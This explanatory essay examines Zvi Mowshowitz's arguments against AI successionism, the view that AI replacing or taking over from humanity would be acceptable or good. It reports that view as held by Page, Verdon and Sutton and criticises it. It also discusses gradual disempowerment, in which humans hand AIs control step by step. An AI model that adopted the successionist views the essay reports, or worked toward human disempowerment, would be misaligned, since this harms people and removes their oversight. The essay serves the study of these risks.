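# Zvi Mowshowitz's objections to AI successionism

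## What is AI successionism, and what has Zvi Mowshowitz written about it?

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for artificial intelligence to replace humanity or take control of the future from it. Humans could die out, or they could survive but lose all say over what happens next. Most people who discuss the idea have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

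Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is probably the best-known person to voice the view. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) repeats a Business Insider account that Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. (Speciesism, as it is usually spelled, is giving a being's interests less weight only because of its species.) Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from trial and reward, has defended a version of the view. So has Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who started effective accelerationism (e/acc) online in 2022. The movement favours developing AI and other technology as fast as possible.

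Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, has argued against successionism since 2023. He has made his case in replies to particular people, often within long posts about something else, rather than in a single treatise.

### Inevitable, acceptable, desirable

Arguments about succession tend to shift between the claims that replacement is inevitable, that it is acceptable, and that it is desirable. The first is a forecast. The other two are value judgements, and calling replacement acceptable is a much weaker claim than calling it desirable.

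Someone who expects AI to push humans aside whatever governments do, and who dreads it, is not a successionist, because they believe only that the outcome is inevitable. Mowshowitz comes fairly close to this position. In early 2025 he wrote in Don't Worry About the Vase about gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose control step by step as they hand decisions to AI, without any sudden takeover. He called this the "baseline scenario" for the arrival of superintelligence, even if developers learn to make each system do what its user wants. A baseline is what happens if nobody changes course, so he was predicting something weaker than inevitability, and he was warning against it.

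A person can find it acceptable for AI to replace humanity without thinking that outcome certain, or better than one in which humans stay. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes, for example, a researcher at a major AI company who told a reporter over drinks that it would be all right if humans did not survive. Developers had trained AI on human writing, he reasoned, so in some sense the human spirit would live on, and "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with it".

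Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, goes further. He uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and valuable that one would prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future. This is a claim about what is desirable, and it could hold even if nobody ever builds a worthy successor or somebody builds an unworthy one first.

The claims are not fully independent. Someone who wants a certain kind of AI to take over presumably also finds a takeover by that kind of AI acceptable, but not necessarily a takeover by any other kind. Someone who believes in worthy successors can still regard replacement by a system with no inner life and a pointless goal as a catastrophe.

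The claim that AI will inevitably replace humans is separate from the claim that this would be acceptable. Whether replacement is inevitable depends on how the technology develops and whether people can agree to hold back. Those facts don't settle whether it would be acceptable, since a disaster that nobody can stop is still a disaster. Likewise, showing that humans could stop it does not by itself give Faggella a reason to want to.

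In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit offers a theory of why these claims appear together. He argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, so cultural evolution will produce ideologies that relieve the pain by presenting humanity's replacement by AI as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable". Any of these can provide comfort, which would explain why people seldom specify which one they mean. This hypothesis about the idea's appeal has no bearing on whether the idea is correct, and a successionist could reply that belief in a permanent human future is comforting too.

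Mowshowitz had made a related complaint about e/acc in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023), whose title comes from Verdon's online pseudonym. He wrote that e/acc had grown loud by "combining several exclusive positions into one label". He thought some of these positions were reasonable. He cited surveys in which perhaps 15% of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed the position he attributed to Verdon, that human extinction would be fine. He urged the rest to drop the label and say what they believed. The 15% figure is rough, as he acknowledged, but it is a reason not to treat every accelerationist as a successionist.

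### How the word spread

People were speaking of "succession" before "successionism" was in common use. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes Sutton as saying in July 2023 that "we should not resist succession". By September 2025 Mowshowitz was calling Sutton a "successionist" in passing, without defining the word, as if readers knew it. Kulveit's essay was online the following month. "Successionism" also appears in the title of *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk and rationality.

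The terminology was still unsettled, though. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal ran an essay that called much the same people "Cheerful Apocalyptics". According to the summary in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the essay's writer described their view as a "niche position in the AI world" but one with influential believers.

The Vox report of 28 May 2026 brought the newer word to general readers. Its reporter had attended an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Not everyone there accepted the name "AI successionist", which Vox calls relatively new. Some were transhumanists, who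 want technology to remake the human species and hope to keep some version of it going. Others were posthumanists, who looked forward to descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. One biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution. He accepted that only a select group of people would make it through, which seems to mean replacement for everyone else.

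Vox defines successionists more strictly than this report does, as people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and think it wrong to restrain it or even to align it with human values. That definition fits Faggella's audience better than it fits someone who is merely indifferent to AI replacing humanity.

The reporter also concluded that this is "not a fringe view", because the symposium's guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Their attendance shows that some influential people are willing to listen to the idea, but not how many of them agree with it. The evidence supports calling the view "niche, with some powerful adherents", but not much more.

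### Mowshowitz and his way of arguing

Before he wrote about AI, Mowshowitz played the card game Magic, gambled professionally and traded equities. He discusses this career on Complex Systems' *Bet on it*, a podcast whose host got to know him properly through his writing on covid. His newsletter now mainly covers AI, in numbered weekly issues and in longer posts when an event seems to need one, such as *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (2026). Issue 137 came out on 9 October 2025 and issue 189 on 8 October 2026, so he did not miss a week in that year. *LessWrong posts by zvi*, a feed of audio narrations, held 433 recordings by late October 2025.

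Mowshowitz's weekly issues have standing sections, including "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone". The latter featured Kasparov in *AI #43*, from late December 2023. Its heading covers two groups with very different opinions: people who think the danger is small and people who would not mind if AI killed everyone. In issue 137, Mowshowitz used another heading, "Other People Are Excited About AI Killing Everyone", which clearly refers to people who would not mind.

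Mowshowitz usually quotes a statement and answers it immediately, in anything from half a line to several pages. In *AI #43*, while reviewing an app that sells AI romantic companions, he quotes a remark by Verdon, the founder of e/acc, that the "techno-capitalist machine" will find ways to grow, including by hacking people's neurochemistry. Mowshowitz calls this bleak but notes that it is still kinder than nearly every other reaction to the app. The remark bears on what Verdon is prepared to see happen to people, but a reader researching Mowshowitz's views on succession would be unlikely to look for it in a review of a companion app.

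Mowshowitz follows a stricter procedure for podcasts. His main bullet points paraphrase the speaker unless he uses quotation marks, and his own comments go in nested points underneath. He skips whatever he does not find notable. The economist Tyler Cowen called one of these write-ups "very long, very detailed, and very good" in Marginal Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz covers my podcast with Dwarkesh Patel* (2024). In the excerpt Cowen printed, Mowshowitz complains that Cowen's misinterpretations frustrate him.

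This way of writing causes problems for readers who want Mowshowitz's arguments rather than his reactions. He writes for people who have followed him for months, so he often leaves out premises he has stated elsewhere. He also tailors each answer to the person he is answering, so what he says to Verdon, who he thinks would welcome the end of humanity, may not work against Sutton, who thinks some AI futures are good and others bad. Anyone who sets out his case in order has to supply some of the steps, and a critic may fairly ask whether Mowshowitz would accept them.

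His paraphrases also need checking. Those of Sutton are easy to check because a full transcript exists, but those of Verdon are harder. In comments on the LessWrong copy of the 2023 post, several readers objected that Mowshowitz had misstated Verdon's position, and one quoted passages from the e/acc manifesto as evidence.

### The main texts

These posts bear on succession most directly:

- Early December 2023, *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*. He answers Verdon, just after Forbes had revealed the name behind the pseudonym.
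- 29 September 2025, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Richard Sutton*. He answers Sutton, three days after the interview came out.
- 9 October 2025, *AI #137: An OpenAI App For That*. Here the relevant part is the section on people who are "excited" at the prospect of AI killing everyone.

None of the three is entirely about succession. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* opens by defending Verdon against Forbes, because Mowshowitz thinks nobody should reveal a pseudonymous writer's identity, even if he expects that writer's policies to kill everyone. Much of the rest is about how people behaved in the online quarrel and about Verdon's withdrawal from a proposed debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

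The Sutton post follows the order of Patel's interview, *Richard Sutton*, in which "Succession to AI" is the last item. Six of Mowshowitz's seven headings are about how machines learn and whether language models count as intelligent, and he said at the end that these parts had mostly interested him. By then he had also given up on his own procedure, and the post had largely become, in his words, "quoting Sutton and then expressing my mind boggling". In the audio version of issue 137, the section on the excited people takes up under nine minutes of a recording well over an hour and a half long.

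### What he is not against

Mowshowitz's objections to AI successionism do not extend to technology in general. He complains that accelerationists use "decel", their word for opponents of technology, mostly for a group more in favour of technology than 95% of the public. When the investor Vinod Khosla grouped people worried about AI with opponents of progress, Mowshowitz replied that he and almost everyone else worried about extinction from AI were "radically 99th percentile pro-nuclear-power" and in favour of most other things people could build.

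His other writing supports this. In *AI #43* he is pleased that Microsoft is training a language model to do the paperwork for small nuclear reactors, because he regards regulation as the main barrier to nuclear power. In October 2025 he published a long post on environmental permitting, with approving sections on nuclear, solar, wind and transmission lines, and that same week he asked readers to help save funding for mRNA medicine. He also likes a good deal of AI. He called an antibiotic discovered with its help "pretty damn exciting", and he titled a post of 1 October 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Is A Very Good Model*.

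Mowshowitz opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. In October 2025 he signed a public statement against doing so, and explained that the risk of everyone dying, and of humans losing control over the future, would first have to be very low, though not necessarily zero. In 2023 he wrote that he agreed with accelerationists on most of the important issues outside AI, and that they had chosen to fight over one of the few issues where they were wrong.

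## Why does he think a future without humans would be a loss?

Mowshowitz's case that replacing humans would be bad takes up only a few sentences of his December 2023 post on Verdon. He was answering a view that Page and Verdon both seem to hold, that digital minds could matter as much as human ones, or more, and that insisting on humans regardless is a kind of prejudice.

### Page and the charge of speciesism

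The public knows Page's view mostly from people who heard him argue for it. Musk gave his account on Fox News in April 2023, and Mowshowitz retold it that week in *AI 8 people can do reasonable things* (2023). Musk said that he and Page used to talk about AI safety late into the night, and that Page wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. When Musk asked what the plan was for making sure humans would be all right, Page called him a "speciesist".

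Accounts of the quarrel between Musk and Page differ. In the Business Insider account on Astral Codex Ten, it happens at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, and Musk replies that he is indeed "pro-human". Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates it to 2013. Musk says the quarrel is the reason OpenAI exists, so he has some interest in the story making Page look bad.

The physicist Max Tegmark gives a fuller version of Page's argument in his book *Life 3.0*. According to the "Cheerful Apocalyptics" essay that Slashdot excerpted, Tegmark describes Page making a "passionate" case that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution", that restraining digital minds would be wrong, and that people should let the best minds win. This wording was relayed through several sources, and some of it may be Tegmark's.

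Page doesn't spell out his reasoning in either account, but a sympathetic reconstruction might start from the idea that a being matters morally because of its mind, whatever its body is made of. Digital minds could one day have everything that matters in human minds, and more of it. Anyone who ranked them lower because they are not human would then be making the same mistake as a racist, and anyone who held them back would be doing them an injustice.

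Mowshowitz wrote sarcastically that Page's response to a question about the risk to humanity "was that he did not care", and that in Page's view caring about it "would make you a bad person. You know, like a racist." Mowshowitz thought founding OpenAI was about the worst thing Musk could have done in reply, but said he understood the impulse.

This goes a little beyond the story, because Page could have thought Musk's worry showed a bias and still expected humans to be fine. Mowshowitz also does not explain why the comparison with racism fails. One explanation is that a speciesist discounts the interests of other species, and in the story Musk did not propose to discount anyone's interests. He asked whether humans would survive, and a person can want humans to survive while thinking that digital minds matter just as much.

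Some people accept the label "speciesist". spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I'm a speciesist and proud of it* (2023) thanked Musk "from one speciesist to another" and defended the specialness of humankind. Mowshowitz does not commit himself to that position. In the same April post, he mocked Musk's newer plan to build an AI devoted to truth, which would supposedly spare humans because they are interesting. He replied that human flourishing will not be the most interesting possible arrangement of atoms. He added that the plan made more sense from Page's perspective, since it might make the AI "inherently valuable once we're gone". He was describing Page's hope and may not share it, but he wrote as if an AI's inherent value were an open question, which someone who thinks only humans can matter would not do.

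### The case in the e/acc manifesto

Verdon gave his reasons at more length in 2022, writing as beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He begins with physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings, and so to preserve and copy its own structure. Verdon infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy (energy available to do work) and turning it into entropy. In his account, life is one result of this process, and intelligence is a faster version of it because it lets living things spot patterns that help them get resources. He suggests that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, much as a material changes phase.

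He argues from this for succession. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and most free energy lies beyond the solar system. To reach it, "the light of consciousness/intelligence" will have to move into something other than biological bodies. He concludes that helping it do so is one of the best ways to make civilisation grow.

Verdon also addresses the concern that the successors might be "zombies", highly intelligent systems that experience nothing. He sees "no need to worry", because such systems would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. He expects later generations to view people who want the future to keep a human form as we view believers in an Earth-centred universe. He adds that we would not be here if all our ancestors had feared their evolutionary offshoots.

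The physics is the weakest part of the case for succession. *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of views on whether human extinction would be bad, contains the complaint that England's theory is "carrying a lot of weight" for claims it does not yet support. Even a well-supported theory would not tell anyone what to want. A reader of Verdon's notes illustrated this with a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The argument from our ancestors has a similar flaw, because our being glad that they gave way to us did not give them a reason to do so.

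Verdon still has an argument without the physics, and it is the one an opponent ought to answer. If conscious intelligence is good, and if minds without biological bodies can access far more energy than humans can, then keeping the future human could mean far less of what is good. Some of his defenders read him this way. One, commenting on the extinction survey, wrote that entropy in e/acc is like money in Ayn Rand's Objectivism, a sign of being on the right track that has no value in itself.

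### What Mowshowitz replied

His reply in the December 2023 post comes down to four steps. The numbering is not his.

1. The two sides agree about what would happen.
2. They disagree about whether it would be good.
3. The resulting universe "would not provide anything that I value".
4. So people should not bring it about.

Mowshowitz shared Eliezer Yudkowsky's reading of the disagreement with Verdon. Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, had wondered what he and Verdon could usefully debate. They did not seem to disagree about which actions lead to which outcomes, only about whether the outcome was terrible or "Good." Mowshowitz called Verdon's plan "a really mind-blowingly stupid idea", and said that both his personal preference and his notion of what is "best for everyone" involve people surviving.

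The third step is about what Mowshowitz values, while the fourth is about what everybody should do. He needs another premise to get from one to the other, and the most likely candidate is "best for everyone", though he only hints at it. Almost everybody alive would rather that they and their children didn't die, so a plan that kills them all is bad for them by their own standards. Verdon could reply that future minds might be so numerous and so well off that they outweigh the people who lose.

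The word "anything" raises a bigger difficulty, because Mowshowitz doesn't explain in the post why a universe full of minds more capable than ours would contain nothing he values. Perhaps he expects the successors to experience nothing, or to use the galaxy for something pointless. In that case he disagrees with Verdon about what would happen, and the first step is wrong. Or perhaps he grants that they could have rich inner lives and does not care, because they would not be us. Then the first step can stand, but he needs to defend caring only about us.

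A remark from around the same time points towards the first reading. Commenting on an old essay by Sam Altman, Mowshowitz wrote that he was not okay with humanity as a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" under "most definitions". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then does nothing more. The word "most" suggests that he did not object to every non-human future.

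### Do the two sides expect the same future?

Several readers of the December post disputed Mowshowitz's first step, pointing to Verdon's prediction about zombies, which Mowshowitz had left out. One passed on a friend's stronger claim that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because he trusts markets to steer it away from destroying so much value. If that is right, e/acc rests on a forecast that AI will turn out well by default, and the first step is false. Verdon's notes only partly support this claim. They contain the zombie prediction and a lot of faith in markets, but no promise that humans will survive.

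Yudkowsky had described the factual claim he wanted to hear from Verdon, in a statement that Mowshowitz quoted in full. He guessed that Verdon didn't care enough about the prediction of doom to dispute it, and was happy so long as entropy rose faster. Yudkowsky would count it as a substantive response if Verdon predicted that AIs built on almost any design will care about other sentient minds as ends in themselves, and will experience the universe consciously and with wonder. Verdon would also have to predict that humanity's descendants will raise to equality with themselves every human who asks for it, leave the others as they are, and forbid the enslavement of thinking beings. He would have to hold that all this is a "publicly knowable truth about physical reality", and be willing to back off if somebody convinced him that it was false.

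Verdon's published prediction meets one of these conditions, consciousness, but doesn't cover whether the successors would be kind, and a conscious mind can be cruel. Yudkowsky's scenario also isn't human replacement in the ordinary sense, since any human who wants a place in it gets one. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, he objects to AI takeover because he thinks most possible AIs would leave the universe with far less of value, and this objection doesn't depend on preserving biological humans.

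If the systems that take over experience nothing, Verdon fails by his own standard, because he wanted to spread consciousness. He would then have to agree with Mowshowitz that it is reckless to race ahead without knowing what kind of mind one is building. One reader of the December post drew roughly this lesson, saying that the first human-level AI may well not be conscious, which gives anyone who wants to preserve consciousness a reason to slow down.

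If the successors turn out as Yudkowsky described, Mowshowitz has to drop the third step of his argument. A universe of curious minds that look after one another presumably contains something he values, and humans would still be in it.

Verdon and Mowshowitz disagree purely about values in only one case, the one in between, where the successors are conscious but indifferent to humans, and humans die out. Mowshowitz could not call this a success, as Verdon could, but he would have to explain why the successors' experiences count for nothing, or for less than what was lost.

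Nobody in these exchanges offers much evidence about how likely successors are to be conscious. One reader argued that consciousness must be useful, since evolution arrived at it on the way to human abilities, but conceded that happiness probably confers no such advantage. The argument about consciousness shows only that it was the easiest route for animals with brains. On Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander noted in January 2024 that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AIs have nothing like them. He allowed that anything smart enough to outcompete us might be conscious anyway. Verdon's argument also requires competition to continue, because an unconscious system's supposed disadvantage won't matter if it takes the lead first and shuts out its rivals.

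Whether AIs would be kind depends on whether the orthogonality thesis is true, which claims that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. One reader said he mostly agreed with Yudkowsky's hopeful prediction, with some caveats, because he thought this thesis was a poor model of how goals and intelligence go together.

Another reader argued that a dangerous superintelligence is possible in principle even if the thesis is false of individual minds. Even if every sufficiently intelligent agent came to care about sentient beings, someone could put one in a simulation without telling it. They could ask it at each moment what a hypothetical AI that wanted only to make paperclips would do in the situation outside the simulation. A machine would then carry out the answer and wipe the agent's memory. The whole system would act like a brilliant paperclip maker, though the only intelligent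 agent inside it would be kind.

The argument assumes that the kind agent never suspects anything and always answers honestly. More importantly, it shows only that minds with pointless or cruel goals are possible. A successionist can still claim that such minds are unlikely to arise, and a few readers did. Some thought that intelligent beings would tend to be curious and sociable wherever they came from. Others replied that humans care about one another because they evolved among one another, and AI systems have no such history. That seems a serious problem for the hopeful view, but it doesn't show what training will produce.

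Mowshowitz's view of the disagreement changed after Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. In *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, he wrote that all three of them had remarkably similar models of the world, but with "very impactful and important differences that change key decisions". He also noted that Verdon had at least once admitted to valuing things other than growth and free energy for their own sake. In December he had described people who agreed on the facts but had opposing values, whereas he now thought they disagreed somewhat about the facts and shared more values than he had realized.

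### Does preferring humans need a reason?

In his January 2024 essay, Alexander tries to say what a successor would need to have. He describes a happy future in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, with their own art, political squabbles and monuments to the great robots of the past, and remember humans fondly. In a second future, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and erases the records of human history to use their atoms. He could accept something close to the first. The difference is whether the successors are conscious, are distinct individuals, and care about art, philosophy and finding things out for their own sake.

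He doubts that any of this would exist by default in a future without humans. A paperclip maximiser would study physics because that helps it make paperclips, but music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and hard optimisation for some other goal could remove it. He also doesn't expect humans to survive by merging with AI. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster paired with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but now the human adds nothing.

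Mowshowitz's third step looks plainly right when applied to the paperclip story, but it looks wrong when applied to the happy story, unless he thinks those robots' lives are worth nothing. Alexander resists even the happy version and tries to work out why. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and they are more advanced than we are. He bets that even Page would want humans to fight back. He says that calling this speciesist would be like calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

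Alexander argues that people have rights to life, liberty and property, which even a superior mind may not override. He says aliens who would do so are "not as superior to us as they think". This is a better answer to Page than Mowshowitz's, because Alexander grants that digital minds matter and still condemns the killing. But his argument applies only to replacement by force. If humans dwindled over centuries because they preferred the company of machines, nobody's right to life would have been violated. Alexander includes such an ending in his happy story.

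Other opponents of successionism have since argued on LessWrong that no list of traits is needed to justify preferring humans. People love their families without checking whether other families are better, and would refuse to have them killed or sterilised to make room for smarter and happier strangers. On this view, it is enough that humans are our own kind, and people may have goals without justifying them by some universal standard. This view could still allow gradual improvement, provided that each generation comes from the last and endorses the next.

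Readers also objected that a preference isn't good just because it is innate, since humans are also born with an urge to hurt their rivals, and most of us try to keep it in check. The reply was that some urges get in the way of the rest of what we want, while love of one's family mostly doesn't. A harder objection is that if humans may pursue their own goals without justification, so may the founders of AI companies, and perhaps the AIs too. Some people also don't feel attached to their own kind. One reader cared no more about humans 10,000 years from now than about a civilisation of AIs, since he expected neither to share his values, so an appeal to "our own kind" wouldn't give him a reason to prefer the humans.

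Partiality is also hard to reconcile with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, no matter whose it is. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most ways for humanity to go extinct would end civilisation, but AIs that wiped out humans could build their own across many galaxies. An impartial utilitarian can't treat the two as the same loss. She can still oppose an AI takeover because it would kill billions of people, because the AIs might feel nothing, or because extinction is irreversible and it would be wiser to wait until we know more. The last two reasons depend on what we know about the AIs, and the first could be outweighed by the wellbeing of a galaxy of happy machines.

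This should trouble anyone who argues for protecting humanity on strictly utilitarian grounds, but it is less of a problem for Mowshowitz. In a footnote to *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, he remarked that both men seemed to be reasoning in a more utilitarian way "than I would use or think is wise". He can therefore give special weight to people who already exist, and to what they want for their children, without contradicting himself. He does not say in either post how much weight he would give, or whether it would still be enough if the successors were conscious and kind.

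## Does he accept that humans must give way to more capable AI?

Richard Sutton's case for succession depends much less than Page's or Verdon's on what the successors' minds would be like. He argues that AI will end up with most of the power whatever people want, and that they would do better to prepare for this than to fight it. Mowshowitz, who signs statements against superintelligence, agrees with more of this forecast than one might expect, but he denies that the outcome is fixed and sees no reason to welcome it.

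### Sutton's case

Sutton gave two talks on the subject in the summer of 2023. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued in Toronto that June that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He warned that AIs kept in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our "successors".

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised the July talk, "AI Succession", in issue 340 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2023). In his summary, machines overtake humans and then replace them as the main force behind progress. Sutton thought humans could arrange a "comfortable retirement" for themselves if they managed the transition carefully, and he did not say that the machines would kill anyone. Turing Post quotes him as saying that "technologically enhanced humans and then AIs" would be our successors, and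 that this "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

In the September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton gave the argument behind the forecast. It has four premises:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
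4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel said he agreed with all of it.

The conclusion would be true even if people enhanced their own brains and stayed in charge, which few would call human replacement. So even a sound version of the argument doesn't show that humans will lose the future to AI.

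Sutton said the outcomes could be good or bad, but he encouraged people to think positively. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligence would mean they had succeeded. He also asked Patel to take the point of view of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but Sutton said we would understand designed minds and so could change them at will.

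This doesn't describe existing AI very well. Developers train today's models on enormous amounts of data and understand only parts of the result. Patel objected in the interview that people were about to share great power with "entities we don't fully understand".

Sutton then compared AIs to children. He said people can regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in their achievements, or decide that AIs are "not us" and be horrified. He thought this was a choice, though he found it strange that people could choose something they feel so strongly about. Patel answered that kinship isn't much reassurance, since the Nazis were human too and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

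Patel, not Sutton, suggested giving AI good values. Parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president, he said, but they do try to raise children who will behave decently if they ever hold power. Sutton first asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said people still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton accepted that much and added a condition, that change should be voluntary and not "imposed on people".

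### Which premises Mowshowitz grants

In his post on the interview, Mowshowitz noted that Sutton repeatedly distinguished good AI-dominated futures from bad ones and wanted people to choose deliberately between them. Mowshowitz wrote that he could "certainly get behind that", but he did not think people had to accept AI dominance as their only option, or that humans would always be unable to coordinate.

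In both denials, he disputes the first premise. His views on the rest are scattered across posts about other subjects, so matching them to Sutton's list requires some inference.

He would hardly dispute the first premise as a description of the present. In February 2025, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he granted that no "single joint entity" has ever been in control of humanity. But Sutton's argument works only if people stay divided on whether to build superintelligence until it is built. They can agree on that without agreeing on how to run the world. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union shared no vision of the future in 1963, when they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They kept testing underground, so the example also shows how narrow such agreements can be.

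He seems to grant the second premise, that researchers will work out intelligence, at least in the sense that they will learn to build it. In *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argued that each stage in the history of the universe has taken about a tenth as long as the one before, so anyone who expects twenty more uneventful years should explain why. Sutton tells a similar story about dust and stars, but Mowshowitz presents his as a reason for alarm.

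The third premise combines a technical claim with a political one. Mowshowitz accepts the technical claim, that researchers could go past human level. The claim that they won't stop is about what people will decide, so it depends on the first premise. If governments or companies can agree to hold back, we can't safely predict that researchers won't stop.

Mowshowitz accepts the fourth premise almost without reservation. He expects AIs to outdo humans first at all mental work and then at physical work, and he says that people who insist on staying in charge of them will lose to people who don't. He is more pessimistic than Sutton about what comes next, because he thinks humans probably wouldn't survive for long. He points out that humans keep monkeys alive because many of us want to, and that no system of checks and balances among humans would do so. Humans who gave way to AIs would likewise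 depend on what the AIs happened to want.

Mowshowitz wrote that succession "doesn't automatically have to mean doom". Later in the post, he discussed plans to hand over control deliberately, including plans by people who think a handover will happen anyway and hope to manage it well. He had not yet seen a plan with much chance of avoiding human extinction, or one that he expected to preserve much of value. He did not name Sutton, but this is the closest the post comes to answering Sutton's 2023 proposal.

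### From "it will happen" to "we should welcome it"

In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton called AI the "inevitable next big step" for the universe, "in which case it should be embraced". The abstract doesn't explain why inevitability would be a reason to embrace it. People know they will die, and it may be wise to come to terms with that, but they still go to the doctor. If something really is inevitable, it makes sense to prepare for it and make it less bad, but whether to be glad about it depends on what it is.

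Besides appealing to inevitability, Sutton said in the interview that the current state of the world was "pretty bad", which made him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian fed up with the tsar in the early 1900s could still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was on offer. Sutton also warned against "entitlement", the feeling that humans were here first and so should always have things their way. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, and recommended working on local goals, such as one's own family.

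That argument has some force against anyone who wants to fix the values of the whole galaxy for good, but much less against a mother who wants her children to live, which is a very local goal. A company that builds superintelligence also imposes its idea of the future on everybody else, and it is hard to see why that is less aggressive than asking the company not to build it. Nobody made this reply in the interview, but it would fit Mowshowitz's position.

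Sutton's advice may also help make his forecast come true. If enough people believe resistance is pointless, they won't organise any, and humanity will stay as divided as he claims in his first premise.

### How people could give control away

Mowshowitz had been trying for a while, with little success, to explain gradual disempowerment when Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues published a paper on it. He thought they made the case better than he had. His version divides the danger into two phases. In Phase 1, developers have to make AI do what its users want and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they fail, everybody loses. Otherwise Phase 2 begins, and humans have to keep control of a world in which AI is better than they are at nearly everything, by a growing margin.

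An invented example shows why Mowshowitz expects them to fail. Two freight companies each own an AI that does exactly what it is told. At first the AIs propose prices and routes, and a manager at each company approves them. Then one company lets its AI set prices without approval. That company now answers customers in seconds, while the other takes an hour, so it wins their contracts. The manager at the slower company no longer understands most of the proposals and loses money when she overrules them, so the owner takes her out of the process. Next, one of the companies tells its AI to make as much money as possible and lets it sign contracts, hold funds and hire other AIs. The other company has to do the same or close. Both owners would like control back, but whichever takes it back first will lose the business.

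Neither AI has disobeyed, rebelled or plotted with the other, and Mowshowitz insists that the scenario doesn't depend on any of this. He expects governments and individuals to face the same pressure, until people no longer make the important decisions at any level.

The paper explains why this would be worse than other kinds of upheaval. Economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without them. Kulveit and his colleagues stress taxes, since a state funded by AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Mowshowitz thinks taxes matter less than people's power to strike, rebel or not turn up for work. Even dictators have had to keep their subjects alive and productive, which a ruler with AI workers and AI soldiers would not need to do.

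Tyler Cowen, who was "very far from convinced", asked when humans were ever in control and thought rival AIs were more likely to check one another than to unite against us. Mowshowitz answered that human preferences, however unequally weighted, have been the main influence on events, and that nobody had predicted a conspiracy. He thought competition among AIs makes things worse, because then not even the AIs can protect us.

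*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a better objection, arguing that the most convincing versions of the story depend either on misaligned AI or on a small group of humans gathering power. In the second case, a few humans would still rule. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post suggested that "corrigible" AIs, which let their users correct them, could address the problem directly, though he admitted that the technique was still mostly a concept.

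In the freight example, the owner could tell her AI to make money but to hand back control whenever she asked, and an obedient AI would comply. Governments could require every company to keep this right if doing so loses them little business, but if it loses them a lot, the companies that keep it will disappear. Mowshowitz assumes that the loss is large, and he may be right, but his argument depends on that assumption. Sutton's fourth premise depends on it too, because an AI that reliably answers to its owner gains power for the owner.

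### Can he expect this and still call it avoidable?

Mowshowitz can sound like a gloomier Sutton, because he expects humans to lose control by default and thinks that preventing it would take coordination on a "completely unprecedented scale". In the February 2025 post, he wrote that simply not building superintelligence did not seem "on the table". He even thought it possible that humanity had already passed the point of no return, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released r1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Seven months later, however, he told Sutton not to assume that humans would always fail to coordinate.

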